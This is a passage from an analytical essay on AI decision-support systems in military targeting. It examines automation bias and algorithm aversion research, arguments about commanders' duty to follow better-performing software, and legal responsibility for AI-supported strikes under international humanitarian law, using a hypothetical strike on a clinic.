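The paper also measures algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and the paper concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias, the tendency to follow bad advice. But the figure is probably much too high. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, 44 per cent of them with AI advice and half of those easy, which makes about 519 easy rounds with advice. The comparison uses 516 rounds, so it must include nearly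 all of these, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Since the paper counts only a switch as following advice, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would seem to count as rejecting the advice. The result on wrong advice does not have this problem, because it counts only people who switched.

### How close the experiments come to a headquarters

In the easier rounds, survey participants could see the object directly, which a commander often cannot. The survey also gave them advice that was wrong about half the time. A headquarters would not keep such an unreliable system for long, and people treat reliable systems differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software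 may therefore produce fewer errors in total but leave its users less likely to catch those that remain.

The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. Respondents had no superior waiting for a reply and were not tired from a third night on duty. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly criticises current tests of AI models for revealing little about how people use them under stress, in a hierarchy and short of time. The survey also could not detect errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. The delayed blood delivery in the colonel's case is closer to that kind of error, since the forecast of a quiet day gave her staff no reason to look again.

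Stress may also make people reject correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it under extreme pressure. An approval process designed only to make officers more suspicious of software could make such mistakes more likely.

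The US Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing has worked on human-machine teams for battle management, a setting closer to a real headquarters. Trials of AI-generated courses of action can measure how quickly the software produces plans and how good they are. To test whether officers would notice a bad plan, the organisers would have to include some, without warning, among many good ones.

### Freedom to refuse

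Every commander who uses a decision support system is formally free to reject its advice. Simpson's chapter explains how that freedom could become hard to use. He begins with the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The program's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be decisive. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to have it too.

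He gives the example of a system that recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The system may have calculated that few enemy soldiers are nearby and that only a tank can reach a crucial bridge in time. The commander may see none of this reasoning and know only that the plan contradicts her training and that the system has usually been right.

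If the commander rejects the system's plan, she can defend herself by pointing to accepted tactics, but she may give up a decisive advantage. Simpson argues that she isn't free to give it up for the sake of an explanation. A patient may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain because the risk is the patient's own, but a commander risks other people's lives and owes it to them to achieve the objective with as little danger as possible. If her armed force knows that following the system does this better, she has a duty to comply and is to blame if she overrides it.

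Simpson concludes that responsibility will move from commanders to the people who authorise and regulate the system. A commander who uses the system as instructed would deserve neither blame for its failures nor praise for its successes. If he is right, the official position that the commander remains responsible would make her answer for a choice she had a duty to make.

A hypothetical calculation shows why his argument has force. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 95 per cent of the time and the commander 85 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The system is right and she is wrong in 14.25 per cent of cases, and she is right and the system is wrong in 4.25 per cent. So when they disagree, the system is right about 77 per cent of the time. A commander who regularly overrode it on instinct would usually be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

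But she may have information that the system lacks. If a liaison officer calls to say that the building is a clinic, and such a call is ten times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right, the chance that the system is right falls from 77 to about 25 per cent. She should then refuse, even though the system's overall record is better than hers. She should also weigh the harm of wrongly approving against the harm of wrongly refusing. Without the call, there is still a 23 per cent chance that the system is wrong, which is enough reason to wait until morning if the delay would do little harm. A duty to use the system because its record is better therefore does not require her to follow every recommendation.

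Simpson's condition that the armed force *knows* the system does better is also hard to meet. AlphaGo's successor learned from 4.9 million games against itself, each with a clear winner. Wars are few, the enemy adapts, and Simpson notes that nobody can find out afterwards what the rejected plan would have achieved. An armed force might gather enough evidence to trust a system with a narrow, repetitive task such as shooting down missiles, but I see no comparable evidence for choosing which buildings in a town to bomb.

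Commanders may come under pressure to approve AI recommendations before the evidence justifies it. Doctrine currently supports a commander who overrides a strange recommendation. But after a few years of good results, a commander whose override failed would have to explain why she ignored a system her superiors had approved. If she had approved a recommendation that failed, she could point to everyone else who had trusted the system.

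### Could the same software make review better?

Some experienced commanders welcome AI in targeting as long as people still make the decision. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, favours it because it can process far more data than people can, according to Task & Purpose. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. The distinction is sound, but when the person approving a recommendation has no way to check it, it is unclear whether the AI is supporting those steps or controlling them.

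The article in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that AI could improve human review. It explains that in British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. Software could help both by finding similar past cases or warning that a strike would upset an ally. It could also act as a "live red team" by looking for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation before anyone approves it.

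An AI critic could help with two of the three conditions. It can search for objections to 1,000 targets much faster than 42 officers could, and it would give a commander who wants to refuse a written reason to show her superiors. To meet the remaining condition, independent information, it would need its own sources, such as a new satellite image or a health ministry's list of clinics. A second model that used the same out-of-date database would probably repeat the mistake about the clinic.

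War on the Rocks concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that people may defer to a sophisticated critic as readily as to a sophisticated adviser. Some useful checks don't need AI. If the software had refused the colonel's approval until somebody confirmed a building last checked fourteen months earlier, she would have had a reason to call and check.

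## When is a commander legally responsible for an AI-supported decision?

A prosecutor could argue on two grounds that the colonel is criminally responsible for the attack on the clinic. Direct liability treats her own order as the crime, while command responsibility makes her liable for failing to prevent or punish a crime committed by people she commands. Direct liability is the obvious basis for a charge because she approved the strike herself. Command responsibility would matter if her targeting officer had known that the building was a clinic and proposed the strike anyway.

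### When the order itself is a crime

The most relevant war crime is intentionally attacking civilians or civilian buildings. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person who orders this crime is liable just like one who carries it out. Prosecutors must prove that the commander meant to attack the people or building and knew that they were civilian. The statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists, so proving that she could have found out is not enough.

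The colonel meant to destroy the building, but she thought it was a communications post. At the ICC, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. The statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether relying on faulty AI-generated intelligence is a *reasonable* mistake, which is a stricter test. A careless commander who sincerely believed what her screen showed would have a defence under the statute but might not have one under their test. Judges can disbelieve a commander who claims an absurd mistake, but if they think she may have been sincere, they must acquit her of this crime. US courts-martial do require the mistake to be reasonable for many offences.

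AI can also locate a target correctly and still contribute to a crime. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental audio tool estimated his location from intercepted calls, and commanders approved the attack despite warnings inside the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Nobody involved could blame the software for a mistake about who was there. The relevant crime would be launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The warnings would help prove what the commanders expected, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive for killing one senior commander, and that those who approved the strike knew it.

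### The dispute over recklessness

Suppose the colonel suspected that the database entry was out of date, thought there was a fair chance that civilians were inside, and approved the strike anyway to clear her queue. She would be reckless, meaning she knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make her legally responsible.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its commentary on the protocol, the ICRC counts recklessness as wilful, but not ordinary negligence. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo, in 2003. A year later, in the case of Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, its appeals judges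 held that a person who gives an order is liable if they are aware of a "substantial likelihood" that carrying it out will involve a crime.

The ICC's test is narrower. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted the quoted phrase as requiring near certainty, which excludes most recklessness. Scharf and Bazzy want the court to accept *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law term for foreseeing a possible harm and going ahead regardless. They argue that the statute already leaves room for it, but the court's decisions make that argument difficult.

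The colonel's fate therefore depends on both her state of mind and the forum:

| What the colonel thought | Yugoslavia tribunal's test | ICC's test | US dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew it was a clinic | War crime | War crime | Yes, though far more serious charges would apply |
| She saw a serious risk and ignored it | Probably a war crime | Probably not | Yes, if she had a duty to check |
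| She carelessly failed to check | Not a war crime | Not a war crime | Yes, if she had a duty to check |
| She checked properly and the file misled her | Not a war crime | Not a war crime | No |

Recklessness is also difficult to prove when the software has a good reputation. Armed forces buy these systems partly to reduce human error, as Scharf and Bazzy point out, so a commander can say she was trying to be careful. The case against her then depends on what she knew about the system's limitations. If the developer has updated the program since the strike, investigators may not be able to reproduce what it recommended.

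A commander who knows a system's error rate can be confident about each target and still be practically certain that, over many strikes, she will attack some people who are not militants. Scharf and Bazzy repeat reports that Israel's Lavender program was wrong about as many as one in ten of the people it marked as militants. A hypothetical commander who approves 100 strikes on the advice of a system with that error rate would be 90 per cent confident about each target. If the errors are independent, however, the chance that all 100 targets are correct is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent.

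A prosecutor could argue that the campaign as a whole meets the ICC's test of near certainty. The commander's lawyers would answer that the crime is directing an attack against civilians, that a court must judge each attack separately, and that she aimed each one at someone she believed was a militant. The defence probably has the better argument at the ICC. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could more easily convict her, particularly if she had refused an easy check that would have removed most of the errors.

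### When subordinates commit the crime

The best-known early case of command responsibility is the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who led the Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians. His lawyers argued that he had lost contact with many of his units and had neither ordered the crimes nor known about them. A US military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court let the verdict stand, holding that a commander must take the measures in his power to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew about the crimes.

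Later treaties set clearer limits. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors face criminal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the rules, to prevent breaches, and to report any that occur. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* notes that these duties also bind people who command without official rank, including leaders of armed groups.

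Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under her effective command and control if three conditions are met. She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, about the crimes. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress them or to refer them to investigators. The crimes were also "a result of" her failure to control her forces properly. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* records doubt about whether prosecutors outside the ICC must prove this causal link.

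In its 1998 judgment on the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal treated control as the practical ability to stop or punish subordinates' crimes. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, the camp's commander, because he had that power over guards who killed and tortured prisoners. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a prominent local military figure, because prosecutors had not proved that he had such power over the camp.

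The ICC's main case concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose fighters murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The court convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, three to two. The majority thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to control troops in another country. They held that a commander must take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power, but not every measure that seems possible in hindsight.

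These rules apply easily to AI-supported decisions when a human subordinate commits the crime. An officer who attacks people he knows to be civilians commits a war crime even if software put them on a list, and a commander who learns about it must stop him and refer the case for investigation. But if everyone in the targeting cell honestly believes a false marker, nobody there has committed the war crime of attacking civilians, so the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent it.

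### Which states these rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. None of the three belongs to the ICC either, although more than 120 states do. The court can still try citizens of a non-member for crimes committed on a member's territory. The ICRC argues in *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* that command responsibility is part of customary law, which binds all states and applies in civil wars as well as international ones.

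National courts would hear most cases, and their laws vary. Case Matrix Network's *Command Responsibility*, written when the ICC had 123 members, found that at least 16 of them had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. At least 50 other states had some provision for punishing commanders.

US law is stricter on enemy commanders than on American ones. Congress made enemy commanders liable before military commissions if they "should have known" about their subordinates' crimes, but the Uniform Code of Military Justice has no equivalent general offence for American commanders. Yamashita was hanged without proof that he knew of his troops' crimes. In 1971, however, a court-martial acquitted Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, after the judge told the panel that it could convict him of manslaughter only if he had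 actually known what his men were doing.

American prosecutors can instead charge a commander as a party to a subordinate's offence, with manslaughter by culpable negligence, or with the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. A serious charge can be reduced to dereliction, as in a 2002 friendly-fire case. Major Harry Schmidt, a US pilot who believed he was under attack, bombed Canadian troops on a training exercise in Afghanistan and killed four. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but two years later the case ended in a reprimand and the loss of about a month's pay for dereliction.

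### Could software be a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy, a law professor and a law student, propose that courts treat decision support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander has to train human subordinates, step in when they are about to break the law, and discipline them if they do. For software, training would mean designing it to comply with the law, testing it in controlled conditions and correcting its errors and biases. Stepping in would mean monitoring the system during operations and being able to override or stop it. Since nobody can discipline a program, investigators would use its records to find the people at fault.

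Command responsibility is attractive mainly because it sets a lower standard than intent. A commander who should have known that her system would produce unlawful attacks could be liable even if she did not intend them. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this liability to operators, procurement officers and developers, arguing that each commands some layer of the system. They think existing law is flexible enough and doubt that states would agree to a new treaty.

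One objection to treating an AI system as a subordinate is that software does not commit crimes. Article 28 concerns crimes by forces or subordinates, and a war crime requires someone with a guilty mind. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that command responsibility presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that control over a weapon is different. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI has no agency or intent. Even if a court treated the system as a subordinate that the commander had to supervise, she could not be guilty of failing to prevent its crimes unless the court also treated its error as a crime.

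The ICC would also have trouble treating AI systems as a commander's subordinates. Article 22 of its statute prohibits judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The argument for digital subordinates is openly an analogy, although Article 22 may not strictly govern forms of liability such as command responsibility.

Developers and procurement officials fit the doctrine even less well. Most are civilians, and under Article 28 a civilian superior must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The lower standard that makes the proposal attractive applies only to military commanders and people effectively acting as commanders, which hardly describes a contractor's engineer who adjusts an alert threshold.

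Another difficulty is the delay between a commander authorising a system and the system acting, which Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) call "temporal displacement" in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper about autonomous cyber weapons. A commander might approve a system in January that causes harm in March, and truthfully say that she knew nothing about that act. Command responsibility depends on what she knew or should have known about crimes that were happening or about to happen, and a system working at machine speed may give her no warning. Malik and colleagues note that the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard in the Blaškić case, so knowing what a system *could* do would not have been enough there. They think the ICC's wording leaves more room to hold a commander responsible.

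Decision support usually shortens this delay, because someone approves each strike. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether an autonomous weapon's "action" can count as an act for legal responsibility. A court would have less need to settle that question in the colonel's case, because her approval is plainly her act. But the January problem still arises for whoever chose the alert threshold or connected the old database, since that person may know nothing about the strike.

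In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, makes the more modest argument that armed forces should design autonomous weapons so that commanders can understand what the weapons can and cannot do, restrict them to a certain time and place, and investigate unexpected behaviour. A commander who authorises a system for six hours in one valley can reasonably foresee much more than one who authorises it for a year. These steps give a court a standard for what a responsible commander should have done, without treating the weapon as a criminal. If orders or regulations made the steps mandatory, prosecutors could charge a US officer who ignored them with dereliction.

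Scharf and Bazzy also suggest treating software as a "digital co-perpetrator", with the people behind it as accessories. They model this on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped to supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. But the provision the court used covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group of *persons* with a common purpose, including contributions made knowing that the group intends the crime. Katanga supplied men who meant to kill civilians, so his position differs from that of a developer who supplies an unreliable program to officers trying to hit enemy posts. If those officers do plan to attack civilians and the developer knows it, the existing rule already applies without treating the software as a perpetrator.

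### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody could predict or control well enough to deserve blame. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) applied the idea to fully autonomous weapons and concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees that the people involved would be held adequately accountable. It argued that punishment deters future crimes and assures victims that someone guilty has been condemned. In an example from Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship in what looks like a war crime, but no individual is guilty of one because nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

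One argument for holding a commander responsible is that she chose to use the tool. If she knew it could not distinguish clinics from military posts and used it in a town anyway, her choice is good evidence of recklessness. The argument is weaker for a brigade commander whose superiors issued the software, described it as well tested and expected her to use it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack technical expertise, so they may not recognise the danger even in a system they did choose.

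The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies more radically that a mistake involving a machine creates no special gap, because people have always made mistakes in war without committing crimes. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* responds to Heller and disputes that such gaps are inevitable. His comparison is persuasive for a single strike, since a colonel misled by a screen is no guiltier than one misled by an analyst. It is less persuasive when one bad setting produces the same error in hundreds of proposals. Under criminal law, each approval may then be treated as an honest mistake, while the careless decision that caused all the errors is overlooked.

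Criminal law doesn't combine several people's small faults into one offence. Suppose an analyst fails to update the clinic's file, a designer hides the file's date, and neither the commander nor her adviser asks about it. Each has been somewhat careless, and the clinic would have survived if any one of them had done better. A war-crimes prosecutor still needs at least one person who meets every element of an offence. A disciplinary inquiry can deal with each person's share of the fault, so dividing liability among everyone involved works much better for reprimands and dismissals than for prison sentences.

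Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake argue for strict liability, under which a commander could be convicted without proof of intent or even carelessness. They rely on the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, whose widest form made members of a criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that foreseeability is itself a kind of fault, that the Cambodia tribunal refused to apply this form, and that the ICC has never used it. A more basic problem is that strict liability gives commanders less reason to check AI-supported decisions, because they could be convicted however careful they were.

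### Developers and vendors

Engineers have no special immunity from war-crimes law. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because it found that he knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. Knowing that a product will sometimes fail is very different from knowing that it is being used for murder. According to *War Torts*, programmers, designers and manufacturers are directly responsible only to the extent that they wilfully contributed to the crime. The ICC can try only individuals, so it could prosecute an executive but not a company.

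Scharf and Bazzy would go further and hold some developers liable as accessories. Their example is a developer who deliberately trains a model mostly on images of people of colour, out of a prejudiced belief that they are more likely to be terrorists. They also hope that accessory liability would stop developers from avoiding knowledge of how their systems work. It might instead encourage developers to avoid that knowledge, because an accessory normally has to know what she is contributing to. An engineer who never tested a system would be harder to convict than one who tested it and saw it fail.

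Vendors are well protected in US civil courts. After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both under a rule that bars suits over combat activities in wartime.

Contractors have another defence from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Targeting software may not meet these conditions easily, because nobody writes a precise specification for how a trained model will label each image, and the product can change every week. The duty to warn is probably the most useful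 part, because a vendor that hides a known weakness loses the defence. That vendor could also face a claim for defrauding the government, but none of this would directly compensate the families of people killed at the clinic.

### What the state owes

The state is often the easiest party to hold legally responsible, because its armed forces are one of its organs and their conduct counts as its own. Malik and colleagues explain that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the act. The Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility intact even if the court convicts an individual.

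But states owe reparations only for wrongful acts, as *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out. If the colonel's forces made every check the law required and still bombed the clinic, the attack may have been lawful, in which case nobody owes the families anything. Crootof calls this an accountability gap built into the law of war, and it existed long before AI.

Her remedy is "war torts", named after the civil wrongs for which people can sue each other. The 2016 article proposed making states, instead of individuals, responsible for serious violations by autonomous weapons. The 2022 version would make states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. Families would not have to prove what the colonel knew or how the software worked. An armed force that paid for each error would also have a financial reason to fix a bad database.

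States sometimes pay compensation voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, without admitting liability. The settlement took nearly eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice. A compulsory system would require states to agree to pay citizens of countries they are fighting, and those with the most active armed forces would stand to pay the most. Money also does little to satisfy people who want a particular officer to explain her decision.

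A government can pay families or admit responsibility to another state without informing its own legislature. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed who was responsible and whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in a closed session. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily fake a written assurance but would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this claim.

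They compared oversight bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. At most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could receive such a notice under existing law, and only for covert operations run under intelligence powers. The laws that let these bodies see secrets often bar them from examining current operations. Australia's committee, for instance, may not review particular operations at all. Three separate runs of a language model reached the same overall result from the same laws, which helps check consistency but does not replace another lawyer's reading.

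The US already has a stricter rule for some physical attacks. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers killing or capturing specific people, but it need only brief them on offensive cyber operations every three months. Changing the deadline would not be enough to extend the 72-hour proposal to targeting software, because the proposal covers only systems that act without real-time human approval of each engagement. A strike like the colonel's would fall outside it even if she had approved the marker in two seconds.

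## Does better information make a commander more responsible?

The colonel's best defence is that she did not know about the clinic. Courts and inquiries generally judge commanders on the information available when they decided, not on what came to light later. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. His army expected Soviet troops to follow, so it removed most of the people of Finnmark province and destroyed its houses, roads and ports, but the Soviet pursuit mostly did not come.

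A US military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried Rendulic. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in retrospect, but felt "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that the Soviets had excellent troops and could come by land or sea, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges thought he could honestly have believed the destruction was urgently necessary, and acquitted him of that charge, though they convicted him of others.

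The acquittal may well have been a mistake. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), which summarises a book by historians, lawyers and ethicists, reports that Rendulic probably never thought it necessary to destroy the whole region. The Nazi governor of Norway proposed the plan, largely for political reasons, and Hitler ordered it. The judges took Rendulic's account at face value. The rule still stands despite the doubts about the case, but the Lieber Institute argues that it now protects only mistakes that are both honest and reasonable.

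The same tribunal was much harder on commanders who ignored reports they received. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the Balkans, received reports of thousands of unlawful reprisal killings. The judges held that a general cannot plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters, and that he must ask for more if they are plainly incomplete. Data fusion could make this part of the judgment more important, because it gives a commander access to far more reports.

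### Which information counts as available

Several states wrote versions of the Rendulic rule into their declarations on joining Additional Protocol I. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows how they differ. Britain says commanders must base their decisions on information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Canada adds that nobody may judge the decision on information that emerged afterwards. Austria counts only information "actually available". Belgium counts only relevant information that was available at the time and the commander could feasibly have obtained.

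These governments wanted to protect commanders from hindsight. But assessing "all sources" is demanding when one platform connects 179 of them. When Australia made its declaration in 1991, a brigade commander could not get a report from another agency's filing cabinet at four in the morning. If fusion software has imported such a report and linked it to a marker on her screen, a commander today can open it in seconds.

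However, being able to open a document doesn't make its contents reasonably available. If 200 documents are linked to the colonel's marker and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all would take six hours and forty minutes. A busy commander might have seven minutes for one strike, which is enough time to read three. It would be fair to blame her for missing a warning at the top of the list, but not for missing one in document 143.

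If the colonel could search the 200 documents for any mention of patients, doctors or a clinic and get a reliable answer in ten seconds, a reasonable commander would probably do so. Better search tools therefore raise the standard, but only for commanders who have them, know how to use them and have good reason to trust them.

### The duty to check

The Rendulic rule determines which information a court should consider, while the duty of feasible precautions requires attackers to gather information. The main source of this duty, as Queguiner explains, is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack. They must do everything practicable to verify that the target is not civilian and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

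*Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) lists feasible precautions as a rule of customary law, so the duty also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States. Britain, Canada and Germany all define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under this definition, a commander may have to wait an hour for a drone to look at a building, but she need not send a patrol to certain death to do it.

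Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war), explains what the duty means for a commander who relies on other people's information. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 57, under which decision-makers should call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt". Voss also thinks commanders must understand how each kind of intelligence can mislead them. For example, a photograph goes out of date and can't show the inside of a building, and an intercepted call reveals only what the speaker believes. Combining different kinds of intelligence reduces uncertainty, but the commander should still ask how certain the analyst is, what else could explain the evidence, and what further intelligence could disprove the assessment.

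The colonel could have asked that last question about her communications post. A recent image of patients queuing at the door would have disproved the label, and a fusion system can show which drone is close enough to take such an image. By making these checks easier, the software makes more of them feasible, which can make the colonel's duty more demanding.

Fusion also means she has to pay attention for longer. If an analyst changes the building's entry to "clinic" ten minutes after she approves the strike, and the aircraft is still on its way, the duty to cancel applies. Britain limits this duty to people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. In a fast-moving headquarters, somebody therefore has to watch approved targets for changes, or the update will enter a database without reaching anyone who can act on it.

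Commanders are also responsible for how their headquarters gets its information. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal said a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. During that campaign, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still gave the embassy's old address. The committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

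Failing to take precautions breaks the law of war, but the Rome Statute does not list it as a separate war crime. Unless the commander also had the intent and knowledge that a war crime requires, usually the state is held responsible or the commander faces military discipline.

### "Had reason to know" and "should have known"

Courts apply different tests when a subordinate commits the crime. Command responsibility depends partly on constructive knowledge, knowledge the law attributes to a person who should have had it (the previous section describes the other elements). The Yugoslavia tribunal's test was whether a commander "had reason to know", while the Rome Statute's test is whether the commander "should have known".

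The IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of rulings from the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, shows how the judges developed their test. In the 2001 Čelebići appeal, they required only general information that would put a commander on notice of possible crimes. Information that soldiers had been drinking before a mission might be enough. It had to be available to the commander, but he did not need to have read it.

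However, the judges did not punish commanders simply for failing to seek information, as they confirmed in 2004 in the case of Tihomir Blaškić. Four years later, in the case of Bosnian army general Enver Hadžihasanović, they held that a commander's failure to punish earlier crimes could help show that he had reason to expect more, but did not automatically prove it.

A warning could be enough without showing that a crime was likely. Pavle Strugar commanded Yugoslav forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, and he knew before an attack that his troops might shell it unlawfully again. The trial judges required a strong risk. The appeals judges corrected them in 2008, ruling that the information only had to be alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

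"Should have known" appears to be a stricter standard. In 2009, ICC judges confirming the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba interpreted it as a duty to find out what one's troops are doing, even without a warning. This is close to what the Nuremberg judges expected of List. But the trial judges later found that Bemba actually knew about the crimes, and the appeals judges acquitted him, so the ICC has hardly tested the standard.

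Data fusion could widen both tests. Under the Čelebići ruling, an unread report on a shared system might count as available to everyone with access. But the judges had in mind reports addressed to a specific commander, and courts have not yet decided how far the ruling extends to millions of linked files. The information must also relate to the crime in question. In another Yugoslavia case, the judges held that knowing about beatings was not enough to put a prison commander on notice of torture, because torture requires a particular purpose. Similarly, a database entry that correctly identifies a building as a clinic does not by itself give a commander reason to expect a crime, but it might if she could also see that one of her officers was preparing to attack it.

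### Where the warning was

The table below compares four places where a warning that the building is a clinic could appear. In the precautions column, the colonel ordered the strike herself. In the next two columns, an officer under her control ordered it knowing that the building was a clinic, and she failed to prevent or punish the crime. The answers are judgements about how existing rules would probably apply, since courts have not decided a case like this.

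| Where the warning was | Precautions: her own order | Subordinate's crime: had reason to know | Subordinate's crime: should have known | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an unconnected database | Probably no breach by her, unless she could easily have asked for it | No, without some other warning | Possibly, if a responsible commander would have looked | Unlikely, unless connecting it was her job |
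| In the system but not displayed | Breach if she had time and reason to open the file | Arguable, since she had access | Probably, if such checks were normal | Possible, if her duties included the check |
| Dismissed by her staff | Breach by careless staff; also by her if she ignored signs of doubt | Probably, if the report remained open to her | Probably, if she had no system for passing on doubts | Likely for careless staff; possible for her if she tolerated the habit |
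| Seen by her | Breach if she neither checked nor cancelled | Yes, if she also had notice of the planned attack | Yes, if she also should have known of the planned attack | Likely, with more serious charges possible |

If the colonel read and believed the warning but ordered the strike anyway, she might be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, and a court would not need to rely on command responsibility. If her staff dismissed the warning in good faith, they might have been careless without committing a crime, in which case she would have had no crime to prevent.

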